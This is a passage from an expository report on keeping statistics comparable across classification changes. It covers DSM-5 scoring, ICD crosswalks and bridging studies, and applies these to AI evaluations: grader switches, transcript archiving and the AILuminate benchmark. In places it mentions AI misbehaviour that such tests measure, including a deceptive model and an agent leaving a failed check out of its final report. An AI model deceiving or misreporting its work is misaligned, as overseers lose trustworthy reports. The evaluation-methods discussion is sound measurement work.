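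Of the 1,559 new alcohol cases, 56.3% had only those two symptoms and the rest also reported craving, a third symptom, so all of them count as mild. This explains why agreement between the two editions was lowest at DSM-5's official threshold of two symptoms and highest, for all four substances, at four or more. A threshold of four excludes every orphan. It also excludes some people whose DSM-IV diagnosis was based on one abuse symptom, but excluding them evidently reduced agreement less than including the orphans did.

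A count of people with four or more symptoms might therefore be more comparable with the older counts than the official DSM-5 count is. But comparability is no reason to think four is the right threshold for deciding who needs help.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

The usual measure of agreement between two rules is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two rules agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rule finds a disorder. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

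*Comparison of DSM-IV and DSM-5 criteria for alcohol use disorders* covers 304 American veterans who often drank heavily and had joined a trial in primary care. Interviewers assessed them against the criteria in both editions.

| | DSM-5: disorder | DSM-5: no disorder |
|---|---|---|
| DSM-IV: disorder | 222 | 1 |
| DSM-IV: no disorder | 39 | 42 |

The editions agree on 264 of the 304 patients, so p_o is 0.868. Under DSM-IV, 73.4% of patients have a disorder, and under DSM-5, 85.9% do, so chance agreement is 0.734 × 0.859 + 0.266 × 0.141, or 0.668. Kappa is therefore 0.200/0.332, about 0.60.

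Raw agreement is especially misleading when a condition is rare. Suppose everyone with a DSM-IV diagnosis in the 2020 survey also had a DSM-5 one. The editions would then agree on 95.3% of the population, but largely because most people have no alcohol disorder under either edition. Chance alone would produce 85.6% agreement, so kappa would be only 0.67. Most AI misbehaviour tests have the same problem, because the behaviour usually appears in a small share of runs.

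Kappa doesn't show the direction of the disagreement either. Among the veterans, 39 patients gained a diagnosis and one lost it, but kappa would have been almost the same if 20 had gained one and 20 had lost one. Anyone who reports a dual scoring should publish the four counts along with kappa.

### When the old records lack the new symptom

SAMHSA could score only ten of the eleven DSM-5 symptoms in its 2002–2012 records, because its interviewers had not asked about craving. Its estimate of 8.5% was therefore a minimum. Another 8.7% of the population had reported exactly one symptom, and anyone in that group who also craved alcohol would have met the new criteria. The records alone show only that the DSM-5 rate for those years was between 8.5% and 17.2%.

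Data from other surveys can narrow the range but may mislead. SAMHSA cites an older national survey that had asked about craving, in which 4.1% of people with exactly one other symptom qualified because of it. If the same share applied to the drug survey, craving would add about 0.4 points, for a rate of 8.9%. A statistician who relied on this would have expected DSM-5 to raise the rate by about a fifth, but in the 2020 answers the DSM-5 rate was 87% higher. The older survey's figure would have been a poor guide, although craving can't account for the whole discrepancy, since DSM-5 rates were well above DSM-IV rates in 2021 even without it.

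SAMHSA took years to add the missing questions. The *National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH)* (2019) describes how outside experts reviewed draft questions on craving in 2015 and staff tested them in interviews in 2016. The results were poor enough that the agency postponed the change and began a larger redesign. Meanwhile, the survey kept collecting records that nobody can fully score by the manual then in force.

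Accounts differ on when the craving questions were added. SAMHSA lists "additions to the questionnaire beginning in October 2020" among the reasons not to compare that year with others, and HMP Global Learning Network's *Annual SAMHSA Survey Highlights Pandemic's Toll on Nation's Mental Health* includes craving among the October additions. The date matters because 43% of the year's interviews took place between January and March, and the full DSM-5 rule can't be applied to anyone who wasn't asked about craving.

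Craving entered the survey in January 2020, not October. SAMHSA's *2019 National Survey on Drug Use and Health Supporting Statement* (2019) requested approval in August 2019 to add it to the main 2020 questionnaire. SAMHSA's *When did NSDUH make the change from DSM-IV to DSM-5* confirms that the questions on substance use disorders were the same in the first and last quarters of 2020. The questions added in October concerned remote treatment, suicidal behaviour among adolescents, and the pandemic. Richesson and Hoenig's *Key Substance Use and Mental Health Indicators in the United States* (2021) also describes craving as an addition to the 2020 questionnaire as a whole.

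Scoring the same answers by both rules isolates only the effect of the rule change, so it can't make the whole series comparable, even with a complete set of questions. SAMHSA found that people answer differently online and in person, and that weighting can't fully correct for this. To examine the loss of two quarters of interviews in 2020, its statisticians removed the middle two quarters from earlier years' stored data and recalculated the results, which no longer matched those for the full year. *Trends in the Prevalence and Severity of Alcohol and Cannabis Use Disorders* (2026), an analysis of 186,823 adults, avoids the problem by starting in 2021.

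### What to keep from an AI evaluation

An AI evaluator can have a grader reread thousands of old transcripts overnight, provided they contain the information needed to apply the new definition. A record of only the agent's final message, for example, wouldn't show that the agent had left a failed check out of that message.

| What to keep | What it allows later |
|---|---|
| Full transcripts, with every tool call, tool output and available piece of reasoning | Applying new criteria |
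| The result of each attempt at each task | Changing the threshold or removing faulty tasks |
| The grader's exact version, instructions, settings and verdicts | Repeating the old grading on new transcripts |
| The scaffold's code and a copy of the test environment | Running an old model under the old conditions |
| Settings such as reasoning effort, time limits and number of attempts | Telling a change of rule from a change of setup |
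| The model's weights, or lasting access to the exact version | Collecting evidence that nobody recorded |

Outside testers are most likely to lack the model's full reasoning, because some companies show them only a summary. If a later criterion depends on whether a model intended to mislead, these transcripts will be missing evidence needed to score it, as the survey records without craving were. Evaluators can also easily lose track of the grader's version. Companies often offer a model under a general name that points to the newest version, so an evaluator who records only that name may not know six months later which model did the grading.

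Some transcripts, such as successful answers in a test about biological weapons, are too dangerous to publish. The developer can still keep them under restricted access and publish the result for each task.

If an old transcript lacks information that the new rules require, the evaluator may be able to run the old model again and record that information. The new runs won't reproduce the old ones exactly, so the evaluator can use them to estimate how often the model behaves in a certain way, but not to recover its reasoning in a particular earlier run.

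### Changing the AI grader

Replacing the grader changes the rule even if the written instructions stay the same, because two models can apply the same definition differently. Evaluators can address this by having both graders score the same transcripts and having people label some of them to judge between the two.

Imagine 1,000 stored transcripts from a deception test, with these invented results:

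| Old grader | New grader | Transcripts | People labelled | Deceptive, according to people | Estimate for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | Deceptive | 90 | 50 | 45 | 81 |
| Deceptive | Honest | 30 | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| Honest | Deceptive | 70 | 70 | 56 | 56 |
| Honest | Honest | 810 | 162 | 3 | 15 |

The old grader gives a deception rate of 12% and the new one 16%. If the company switched graders between two system cards, the model would appear to have become a third more deceptive. The graders agree on 90% of transcripts, but kappa is only 0.59.

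The human labels help to show which grader is more accurate. By those labels, about 161 transcripts were deceptive. The old grader caught 90 of them and raised 30 false alarms, while the new one caught 137 and raised 23. The new grader flagged 16% of transcripts as deceptive, which is almost exactly the right share. This is partly luck, because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out.

Labelling only the 100 transcripts on which the graders disagree would show which grader is usually right in a dispute, but not how much deception both miss. In the example, people checked 162 of the 810 transcripts in the last group and found 3 cases, which suggests 15 in the whole group. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about 3 to 43. An evaluator who needs the true rate, and not just the better grader, should do most of any extra labelling in this group.

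The labellers should not see either grader's verdict, and at least two people should label some of the same transcripts. If they often disagree, the definition needs work before anyone attributes errors to a grader. Running the old grader twice also helps. If its verdicts differ between runs on 4% of transcripts, some of its disagreement with the new grader is noise.

SAMHSA took a similar precaution with its new questions. The *National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) 2020 Clinical Validation Study*, from the agency's statistics centre (CBHSQ), compared people's answers to the revised questionnaire with structured clinical interviews. Clinicians' interviews can be wrong too, but they let the agency judge the new questionnaire against something other than the old one.

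Published comparisons of AI graders suggest that such checks are worth doing. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that it had compared scores from 11 grader models with human scores on 40 transcripts for Bloom, a tool that generates and grades tests of AI behaviour. The rank correlation with the human scores was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models come from the same company, so changing graders even within one model family could alter results. But 40 transcripts is a small sample, and the confidence intervals for the two correlations overlap.

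A grader's errors can also depend on which model it is grading. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested AI graders that decide whether an answer is harmful. Changing only the style of the answers increased the share of harmful answers a grader missed by up to 24 percentage points. The same grader might therefore rate a new model as safer just because it writes differently from its predecessor. An evaluator should include transcripts from every model in the comparison, with enough human labels to check the newest model separately, and should not correct all the old scores by one average difference.

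If the new grader passes, the evaluator can regrade the whole archive and publish both sets of scores. If the archive is incomplete, it is better to keep the old grader running for a while and report its scores next to the new ones. A grader with public weights makes this easier, because no company can withdraw it.

### Keeping retired models

Developers have good reasons to retire models, since each one ties up computing power and staff. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic listed the loss of research on past models as one of the downsides of retiring them.

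Anthropic's promise about weights removes the worst risk, that nobody could ever run an old model again. It helps outside testers much less, because they need the model running on a server and permission to use it. Anthropic said it was exploring ways to keep some retired models publicly available, which is a weaker commitment. The weights also don't include the scaffold or the test environment, so the evaluator has to archive those separately.

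Until testers can reliably access retired models, they should do their extra runs before a model is retired. They can't know which criteria will be added in two years, but they can record full transcripts, include a wider range of scenarios than the current test needs, and run any draft of a new version of the test. The drug survey went seven years without a craving question, which shows how much can be lost by waiting until a new rule is final to collect the evidence for it.

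## Mapping old categories to new ones

Sometimes nobody can score the old evidence again. A hospital database may hold only a code for each diagnosis, such as 298.9 for unspecified psychosis, without the doctor's notes. To follow a disease across a revision, an analyst then needs a crosswalk, a table that pairs old categories with new ones. The analyst can apply it without re-examining patients or rerunning models. But a crosswalk only relates two sets of labels, and the number of cases recorded under each label also depends on which labels people choose in practice.

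### The General Equivalence Mappings

On 1 October 2015, American hospitals, clinics and insurers switched from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM for recording diagnoses. "CM" stands for clinical modification, a more detailed American version of the ICD. The old version had about 14,500 codes, and the new one has about 70,000. Federal agencies published tables, called the General Equivalence Mappings (GEMs), that connect the two. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2018) describes how to use them.

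| Relation | ICD-9-CM | ICD-10-CM |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Salmonella meningitis | Salmonella meningitis |
| One-to-many | Microscopic blood in the urine | Separate codes for benign essential, asymptomatic and other forms |
| Many-to-one | Simple paranoid state, delusional disorder, paraphrenia | Delusional disorders |
| Combination | Meningitis from the fungus *Histoplasma duboisii* | One code for the infection plus one for the meningitis |
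| Unmatched | No code | Taking too little of a tricyclic antidepressant |

The US health department's *General Equivalence Mappings Documentation for Technical Users* defines a code's complete meaning as every condition that a coder would correctly file under it, given its title, its notes and the index entries that lead to it. Two codes count as equivalent only if their complete meanings match and each translates only to the other. For example, both versions have a code called "Other specified bacterial diseases", but the match is only approximate because the new code includes rhinoscleroma, a chronic infection of the nose that had its own code in the old version. The meaning of any "other" category changes whenever a neighbouring category is added or removed.

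Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, report that only 5% of ICD-9-CM codes map one-to-one. *Assessing the impact of transitioning to 11th revision of the International Classification* reports that about two thirds of ICD-9-CM codes have a single counterpart in ICD-10-CM. The two figures probably measure different things, since a code can have only one possible translation and still differ from it in meaning. An analyst who finds a single entry in a mapping table should therefore check whether it is marked as approximate.

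### Why forward and backward maps differ

A forward map starts from the old codes and a backward map from the new ones. The GEMs have a separate file for each, and the two often don't match. For example, the backward map translates the ICD-10-CM code for a laceration of the right renal artery to the old code for any injury to a renal artery. The forward map translates that old code to "unspecified injury of unspecified renal artery", because the old code doesn't specify which side was injured or how. A record translated from the new version to the old and back therefore loses both the side and the type of injury.

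Converting counts is harder than converting codes. Let N_i be the number of cases in old category i, and w_ij the share of them that belongs in new category j. The count in the new category is then

M_j = Σ_i w_ij N_i

A crosswalk shows which old categories can map to which new ones, but not what share of cases follows each path. Suppose old category A has 100 cases that all go to new category X, and old category B has 300 cases, half of which go to X and half to Y. X then has 250 cases, of which 40% came from A. If A later doubles to 200 cases, 57% of X comes from A, even though the forward shares from A and B haven't changed. Converting back with the old 40% would put 140 cases in A instead of 200. So an analyst can't reuse backward shares when the mix of cases changes.

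CDC warns users that "GEMs are not crosswalks", meaning they aren't ready-made one-to-one tables. They list the plausible translations, and users must choose among them for their own purpose. CDC suggests taking the closest description or the most frequently used code, and documenting the rule. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, derived its own map from the GEMs so that insurers' old payment software could process claims with new codes. It chose the matches that would change payments least, which is sensible for paying hospitals but doesn't help with counting patients.

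Danish researchers made these choices for a whole classification when they mapped ICD-8 directly to ICD-10 (Denmark had skipped ICD-9). In *A unidirectional mapping of ICD-8 to ICD-10 codes*, Pedersen, Eriksson and colleagues (2023) had doctors match 8,596 of the 8,603 old codes by hand, each to exactly one new code. The doctors also scored every match, rating 59% good or perfect and 4% the best available where no good match existed. The chapter on mental disorders was among the lowest scoring. For psychiatric diagnoses, the team relied partly on a 1994 WHO table that offered several new codes for each old one. The mapping is a weak basis for a trend in any single psychiatric diagnosis because the team took the first code listed in most of these cases.

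The right match for an old category can depend on how the data will be used, as it does for "senile dementia". The team matched it to late-onset Alzheimer's disease, the more frequent diagnosis in the Danish registry, which gives a reasonable long series for Alzheimer's. But they advise researchers who need to separate certain from uncertain cases of Alzheimer's to use "unspecified dementia" instead. Both matches are defensible, but they would produce very different histories of the disease.

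### From ICD-10 to ICD-11

WHO publishes maps in both directions between ICD-10 and ICD-11. Its *ICD-11 Implementation or Transition Guide* (2019) cautions that mapped data won't be exactly equivalent to data coded directly. *Assessing the impact of transitioning* used WHO's map to convert American ICD-10-CM codes for all diseases. Of 29,172 codes, 85% had one counterpart in ICD-11, 12% had several and 3% had none.

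ICD-11 moved some conditions out of the chapter on mental disorders. *The development of the ICD-11 chapter on mental disorders* (Volpe, 2017) explains that ICD-10 had divided sleep disorders into "organic" ones, under diseases of the nervous system, and "non-organic" ones, under mental disorders. The revisers considered this distinction obsolete and gave sleep-wake disorders their own chapter. Conditions related to sexual health also moved out. A country that counts "all mental disorders" by chapter will therefore record a drop when it adopts ICD-11, unless it adds the moved conditions back.

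Personality disorders are harder to map because ICD-10 and ICD-11 classify them by different principles. ICD-10 lists types, such as dissocial and schizoid, whereas in ICD-11 the clinician rates how severe the disorder is and can add descriptions of prominent traits. *The ICD-11 classification of personality disorders* points out that dissocial personality disorder closely resembles the new trait of dissociality, and schizoid personality disorder closely resembles detachment. Avoidant and narcissistic personality disorders have no such obvious counterpart, and avoidant personality disorder is common.

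Even when an old type matches an ICD-11 trait well, the severity remains unknown. An old record that contains only "schizoid personality disorder" doesn't show whether ICD-11 would class the disorder as mild, moderate or severe, and no mapping table can add that information. A statistician could still track the total number of people with a personality disorder, though the threshold for diagnosis may also have changed.

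### The missing psychosis diagnoses

Even a straightforward mapping between old and new categories can hide a large break in recorded diagnosis rates. In *Impact of ICD-10-CM Transition on Mental Health Diagnoses Recording*, Stewart, Lu and colleagues (2019) examined ten American health systems with more than 8 million members, from a year before the October 2015 switch to ICD-10-CM to a year after it. They calculated the monthly share of members who received a diagnosis in each of eight mental health categories. The shares for seven categories, including depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, remained stable or changed only gradually.

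In the eighth, psychosis other than schizophrenia and related disorders, the monthly rate fell abruptly from 48 to 33 per 100,000 members. These figures give a fall of 31%, although the paper's text also describes it as almost 40%. In a population of this size, roughly 1,300 fewer people had such a diagnosis each month. The rate fell at all ten health systems, by about 30% at some and 60% at others, and most among people aged 65 or over.

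Most of the old diagnoses used one code, 298.9, for unspecified psychosis. Its counterpart in ICD-10-CM is F29, which has nearly the same title. Diagnoses under this pair of codes fell from 39,628 to 20,763, while diagnoses under the other codes in the category rose from a total of about 8,000 to 14,500. Diagnoses of delusional disorder nearly doubled. Part of that increase may come from the crosswalk, since the GEMs also assign simple paranoid state and paraphrenia to the new delusional disorder code, and Stewart and colleagues don't list those two among their old codes.

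To explain the fall, the researchers looked at the software clinicians use to record diagnoses. A clinician can type a few words and choose from a list of descriptions, each linked to a code. At one site with a large fall, 31 descriptions had led to the old code for unspecified psychosis. Eleven contained "psychosis", eleven "confusion" and five "dementia". After the switch, only 16 of the 31 led to the new code, F29. Those with "confusion" or "dementia" led to codes for disorientation or dissociative disorders, or to no new code. A doctor who picked the same description for a confused 80-year-old before and after the switch would have recorded psychosis in September and disorientation in October.

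At the site with the smallest fall, 14 descriptions had led to the old code, and half of them led to F29 afterwards, about the same share as at the first site. The descriptions were worded differently, though. Thirteen of the 14 contained "psychosis", so those that didn't lead to F29 probably led to other psychosis codes and stayed in the category. The important number is therefore how many descriptions left the whole category, and at this site the only clear case was "confusion".

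This explanation fits a fall that was sudden, differed between sites and was concentrated among older people. But Stewart and colleagues present it as a hypothesis. They examined the descriptions at only two of the ten sites, and a list of descriptions doesn't show how often clinicians used each one. They also had no patient notes. In earlier work, they had found that the notes for many first diagnoses of psychosis under the old codes, especially in older adults, recorded no clear symptoms of psychosis. The lower rate may therefore be closer to the truth, even though the drop was an artefact.

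All ten systems used software from the same vendor, so the result may not apply elsewhere. A Medicare study described in *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* found that psychoses among hospital inpatients rose by 10.9% at the switch. The patients were different, and the definition of the category probably was too. But with one effect of −31% and another of +11%, it isn't safe to correct a psychosis series with a factor from someone else's data.

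### Actual coding in the Veterans Affairs system

In *An AI Method for Assessing Coding Consistency in a Large Dataset*, Nelson, Yin and colleagues tested the mappings across all areas of medicine in the US Veterans Affairs health system. The forward and backward maps disagree, so the researchers ignored direction and grouped together all old and new codes that the GEMs connect, directly or through other codes. This produced 6,707 clusters, with each code in exactly one. If clinicians coded as the mappings imply, patients would move from old to new codes within a cluster, and the cluster's total would continue as before.

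The team then trained a model for each of the most used clusters on weekly counts from 2001 to September 2015. Each model predicted the next week's count from the previous twelve weeks' counts and other data, such as numbers of visits, laboratory tests and prescriptions. In the first week after the switch, the actual count differed from the prediction by more than four standard deviations of the model's earlier errors in 323 of 687 clusters (47%). The changes also varied widely between hospitals and clinics, although all of them had the same mappings.

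Four standard deviations can be a small change for a common and stable diagnosis. If a count is usually within 100 of a prediction of 10,000, a shift of 4% is enough to reach that level. So the 47% doesn't mean that almost half of all diagnoses became useless for research. The published version, *Are ICD codes reliable for observational studies?* (2024), adds a manual review of a random sample of clusters. The reviewers judged the changes problematic in 66% of the sampled clusters and found no apparent explanation in 37%.

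Yoon and Chow (2017), in *Comparing chronic condition rates using ICD-9 and ICD-10 in VA patients*, had reached a milder conclusion about the same health system: yearly rates of most of the 34 chronic conditions they compared were similar before and after the switch. The exceptions included mental health and substance use conditions, whose rates fell for reasons Yoon and Chow could not explain. Yearly rates of broad conditions are less sensitive than weekly counts of narrow clusters, which probably explains much of the difference between the studies.

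The width of the categories matters in private insurance data too. Ellis and colleagues grouped the same claims, from more than 18 million people, in three ways. None of WHO's 19 broad chapters had a rate that changed by 20% or more at the switch, but 20 of the health department's 127 payment categories did, as did 46 of another agency's 282 categories. The rate in the payment category for heart attacks rose by 132%, mainly because the department had added a common type of heart attack to it. Broad categories are more stable because most cases that change code stay within them, but a chapter on all circulatory diseases is of little use to someone who studies heart attacks.

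### A crosswalk for an AI safety benchmark

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and universities. It sends a chatbot prompts designed to elicit harmful answers and grades it by how often its answers violate a written standard. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which has 12 hazard categories with 1,000 prompts each in the official test. Vidgen and colleagues introduced the previous release, version 0.5, in 2024. They listed 13 categories but had written prompts for only seven.

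| Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 | Relation | Old results to compare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, child sexual exploitation, and three categories of crime (violent, nonviolent and sex-related) | The same seven names | One-to-one, approximate | Yes, but from other prompts and another grader |
| Privacy, intellectual property, defamation, sexual content | The same four names | One-to-one by name | None |
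| Specialized advice, elections | Specialized advice | Many-to-one | None |

Every old category has a place by name in the new version, but not all the results can be compared. Five of the twelve new categories have no earlier figures, and results for an election category can't be separated from the published result for specialized advice, which also covers financial, medical and legal questions. The seven categories that were tested before match only approximately, because MLCommons bought new prompts from three suppliers and replaced a single openly available grader with a group of AI models whose identity it keeps secret.

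The overall result changes even if a chatbot behaves as before. Suppose it gives violating answers to 2% of prompts in each of the seven old categories and 10% in each of the five others. Its average violation rate is 2% over the old categories and 5.3% over all twelve. A reader could easily mistake this increase for a decline in safety.

| Comparison | Valid? | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
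| Two chatbots' results for hate, both on version 1.0 | Yes | Confirmation that MLCommons had not replaced prompts in between |
| One chatbot's result for hate on version 0.5 and another's on 1.0 | No | Both chatbots run on the same version |
| Overall results on versions 0.5 and 1.0 | No | Both versions run on the same chatbots, with a separate average for the seven shared categories |
| Answers about elections on versions 0.5 and 1.0 | No | No remedy, since version 0.5 had no election prompts |

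AILuminate's categories also resemble the search terms in Stewart's study in one respect. MLCommons assigns each prompt to one category, but the people who label answers record only whether an answer is unacceptable under any category, not which one. If a chatbot answers a privacy prompt with a defamatory lie, the violation counts towards privacy. The privacy figure is therefore the share of answers to privacy prompts that were unacceptable, and it would change if MLCommons filed the prompts differently. If a later version categorized violations by the content of the answer, version 1.0's labels would lack the information needed for a comparison.

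Splitting a category also makes results harder to compare. Version 1.0 includes hacking among nonviolent crimes. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 prompts in that category are about hacking, and a chatbot gives violating answers to 12% of those and 4% of the rest, for an overall result of 6%. If the next version gives hacking its own category, perhaps to match the cyber thresholds in companies' safety frameworks, the same chatbot's result for nonviolent crimes falls to 4%, and a careless developer could report this as progress in a system card.

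To recover the old figure, an evaluator has to weight the new categories by their old proportions: 0.25 × 12% + 0.75 × 4% = 6%. An unweighted average gives 8%. A crosswalk leaves out these proportions, and only someone who can look at the prompts can supply them.

The main advantage AI evaluators have over anyone working from a database of old diagnosis codes is that they can usually look at the original cases. CDC advises researchers who have a limited number of cases and access to the medical records to recode each case directly instead of using a map. A benchmark with 12,000 prompts is small enough for that. Its publisher can assign every prompt both an old and a new category, then calculate results under either scheme from the same answers.

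Only MLCommons can map the prompts in AILuminate's official test from old categories to new ones, because it keeps them confidential to stop developers from training on them. Outsiders can request a practice set of the same size, a tenth of which is public. But MLCommons could publish how many official prompts moved between each pair of categories, and each tested chatbot's violation rate on each of those groups, without revealing any prompts.

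## Coding the same cases twice to measure the break

Statisticians measure how many cases a revision moves with a bridging study, in which they code one set of cases under both versions and compare the counts. A crosswalk can't show this. The best-documented example is the American study by Anderson and colleagues of the change from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in death statistics. It covers all causes of death and has little to do with psychiatry. Its list of 113 causes has a line for suicide but none for mental disorders as a group. But the method works for any recorded diagnosis, and the psychiatric comparisons are far smaller.

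American statisticians have published such studies at least since the ICD's fifth revision, which the country adopted in 1939.

### Two codes for 1.85 million deaths

Every American death certificate from 1996 already had an ICD-9 code. The National Center for Health Statistics processed the same certificates again with new software for ICD-10. One program coded each condition the doctor had written down, and a second applied the ICD's rules to choose the underlying cause. Because the certificates were the same, any difference between the ICD-9 and ICD-10 results came from the classification, its rules or the software.

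The statisticians also had to compare matching categories. The old published list had a single line for "accidents and adverse effects", but the new list separates accidents from the adverse effects of medical care. Dividing the count on one line by the count on the other would have mixed a change in the list with a change in the coding, so they first regrouped the ICD-9 codes to fit the new list.

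The software could not process about 20% of the records. Staff set aside more than 450,000 to code by hand but finished only 13,703 before publication. The study also left out about 40,000 other records because the original certificate gave the cause as under investigation, or gave one that later proved wrong, and nobody had corrected the stored input files. The study therefore covered 1,852,671 of 2,314,690 deaths, or 80%.

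The missing 20% were not a random selection. The software routinely rejected rare causes, deaths in pregnancy and childbirth, some injuries, and deaths from surgery or the adverse effects of drugs, as well as any certificate with wording it did not recognise. Anderson and colleagues argued that this would seldom bias the results. The measured effect for a cause is unbiased if the missing deaths would have changed category as often as the others, however few of its deaths the sample includes. It is fair to assume this for pneumonia, since the sample contained about 87% of pneumonia deaths, but much less safe for motor vehicle accidents, where it contained about 40%.

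Staff later coded nearly all the remaining records. Miniño and Anderson's *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File on Comparability* describes a file of 2,318,212 deaths in which only 21,290, or 0.9%, lack an ICD-10 code, so we can check how much the hard cases mattered. The table gives the number of deaths under ICD-10 divided by the number under ICD-9, with final figures from CDC's *Comparability ratio*.

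| Cause of death | Preliminary ratio | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.698 | 0.697 |
| Cancer | 1.007 | 1.009 |
| Suicide | 0.996 | 1.002 |
| HIV disease | 1.064 | 1.082 |
| Nephritis and related kidney disease | 1.232 | 1.256 |
| Accidental poisoning | 0.89 | 1.04 |
| Pregnancy and childbirth | Not published | 1.14 |

The preliminary study was accurate enough for the common diseases, but not for accidental poisoning. The early ratio of 0.89 for accidental poisoning comes from Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death*, a guide that used the national centre's figures from December 2000. Five months later, Anderson and colleagues withheld that ratio as unreliable. Anyone who had already used it would have expected ICD-10 to reduce the count by 11%, but it increased the count by 4%.

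The Wisconsin guide also gives ratios for the causes of death closest to psychiatry, 1.20 for drug-induced deaths and 0.97 for alcohol-induced deaths. The drug ratio may be unreliable, because drug deaths were among those the software tended to reject.

AI evaluations also have hard cases, such as transcripts that are too long for the grader or that the grader refuses to judge because they contain dangerous material. If an evaluator drops these transcripts, the comparison may leave out much of the behaviour it is supposed to measure. The evaluator should at least report how many were dropped from each category and have people grade a random sample of them. The 13,703 hard death certificates would likewise have been more useful if they had been a random sample rather than the ones staff happened to finish first.

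### The comparability ratio and the fall in pneumonia

The comparability ratio is

C = D_new / D_old

where D_new and D_old are the counts under the new and old versions. To make an earlier year's count comparable with later ones, a statistician multiplies it by C:

adjusted count = D_old × C

In the 1996 sample, influenza and pneumonia caused 72,371 deaths under ICD-9 and 50,526 under ICD-10, so C is 0.6982.

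| Influenza and pneumonia | 1998, ICD-9 | 1998, adjusted | 1999, ICD-10 | Published change | Change after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 91,871 | 64,144 | 63,686 | −30.7% | −0.7% |
| Age-adjusted deaths per 100,000 people | 34.6 | 24.2 | 23.5 | −32.1% | −2.9% |

The published totals suggest that 28,000 fewer Americans died of influenza and pneumonia in 1999 than in 1998. After adjustment, the difference is 458, which could be due to chance.

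The drop came from ICD-10's broader rule about pneumonia (influenza alone had a ratio of 1.01). The same rule helped raise the count for stroke by 6%, for chronic lung disease by 5% and for septicemia (blood poisoning) by 19%. Some deaths moved to accidents. Suppose an elderly man falls and dies of pneumonia two months later, and his doctor lists the fall only as a contributing condition. Under ICD-9, the coder would choose pneumonia as the underlying cause, because the fall could count only if it had happened within four weeks of the death. Under ICD-10, the coder would choose the fall.

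Under ICD-10, heart disease gained deaths that had been coded as pneumonia but lost more deaths than it gained, because coders must ignore "cardiac arrest" if the certificate lists something more specific. Although the ratio of 0.986 is close to 1, it represents 8,841 fewer deaths in the sample.

These shifts also changed the ranking of the leading causes of death for 1996. The first five places stayed the same.

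| Rank | Under ICD-9 | Under ICD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Influenza and pneumonia | Diabetes |
| 7 | Diabetes | Influenza and pneumonia |
| 8 | HIV disease | Alzheimer's disease |
| 9 | Suicide | HIV disease |
| 10 | Chronic liver disease | Suicide |

Suicide dropped a place, though its count hardly changed, because Alzheimer's disease entered the list above it. Chronic liver disease fell out of the top ten even though its death count rose. The same can happen when a safety benchmark ranks hazards by how often a chatbot gives harmful answers, so a change in rank is poor evidence about any one category.

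The bridging study helped test the new version as well as adjust the old figures. Under ICD-10's convention, coders could count a vehicle in a fatal accident as a motor vehicle only if this was stated on the death certificate, and the preliminary ratio for motor vehicle accidents was only 0.85. American officials decided that coders could assume a motor vehicle was involved if the accident happened on a highway or road, and applied this rule starting with the first 1999 figures. The final ratio was 0.95. The statisticians also found errors in the software's decision tables that had reduced the counts for tuberculosis and viral hepatitis.

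A comparability ratio measures the new version as people and programs apply it, including their mistakes. If an evaluator fixes a bug in the new grader after a bridging study, they need to recalculate the ratio.

### Why a ratio of 1 is not enough

A comparability ratio, like a published rate, shows only the net change, so it can be 1 even if many cases have moved.

In *The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10*, Richardson (2006) used the nearly complete file of 1996 deaths to count movements in both directions.

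| Cause of death | Both versions | ICD-9 only | ICD-10 only | Ratio | Share of old cases lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 55,687 | 26,615 | 1,485 | 0.69 | 32% |
| Malnutrition | 2,492 | 1,015 | 1,043 | 1.01 | 29% |
| Alcoholic liver disease | 10,420 | 1,542 | 1,551 | 1.00 | 13% |
| Suicide with a firearm | 17,791 | 93 | 114 | 1.00 | 0.5% |

Malnutrition lost almost as large a share of its old cases as pneumonia did, but a similar number of new cases replaced them. Statisticians can therefore safely continue the series of total malnutrition deaths, but anyone studying who dies of malnutrition, and where, is looking at a substantially different group of people after 1998.

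DSM-5 had a similar effect on post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). DSM-IV had 17 symptoms in three groups, one of which combined avoidance with emotional numbness. DSM-5 has 20 symptoms in four groups and requires at least one symptom of avoidance itself. A soldier who feels detached and has lost interest in life, but doesn't avoid reminders of the trauma, could qualify under DSM-IV but not DSM-5. Another soldier might qualify only under DSM-5, because one of the symptoms he needs to meet the criteria is new to that edition.

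Charles Hoge and colleagues compared the two definitions in *The prevalence of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in US combat soldiers* (2014), using checklists from 1,822 American infantry soldiers. According to Military Times' *Experts concerned about discrepancies in old new PTSD criteria* (2014), 221 soldiers met the DSM-IV criteria and 216 met those of DSM-5, which gives a ratio of 0.98. But 67 of the 221, or 30%, did not meet the new criteria, and 59 of the 216, or 27%, had not met the old ones. (The two pairs of figures imply slightly different overlaps, 154 and 157, possibly because some soldiers left questions blank.)

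The total barely changed, but the 30% matters to soldiers whose treatment or pension depends on the diagnosis. In an editorial quoted in Healio's *DSM-5 PTSD screening may miss previously diagnosed soldiers* (2014), the psychiatrist Alexander McFarlane asked for a transition period between the legal use of the two editions, so that veterans would not lose their rights while officials examined the effects.

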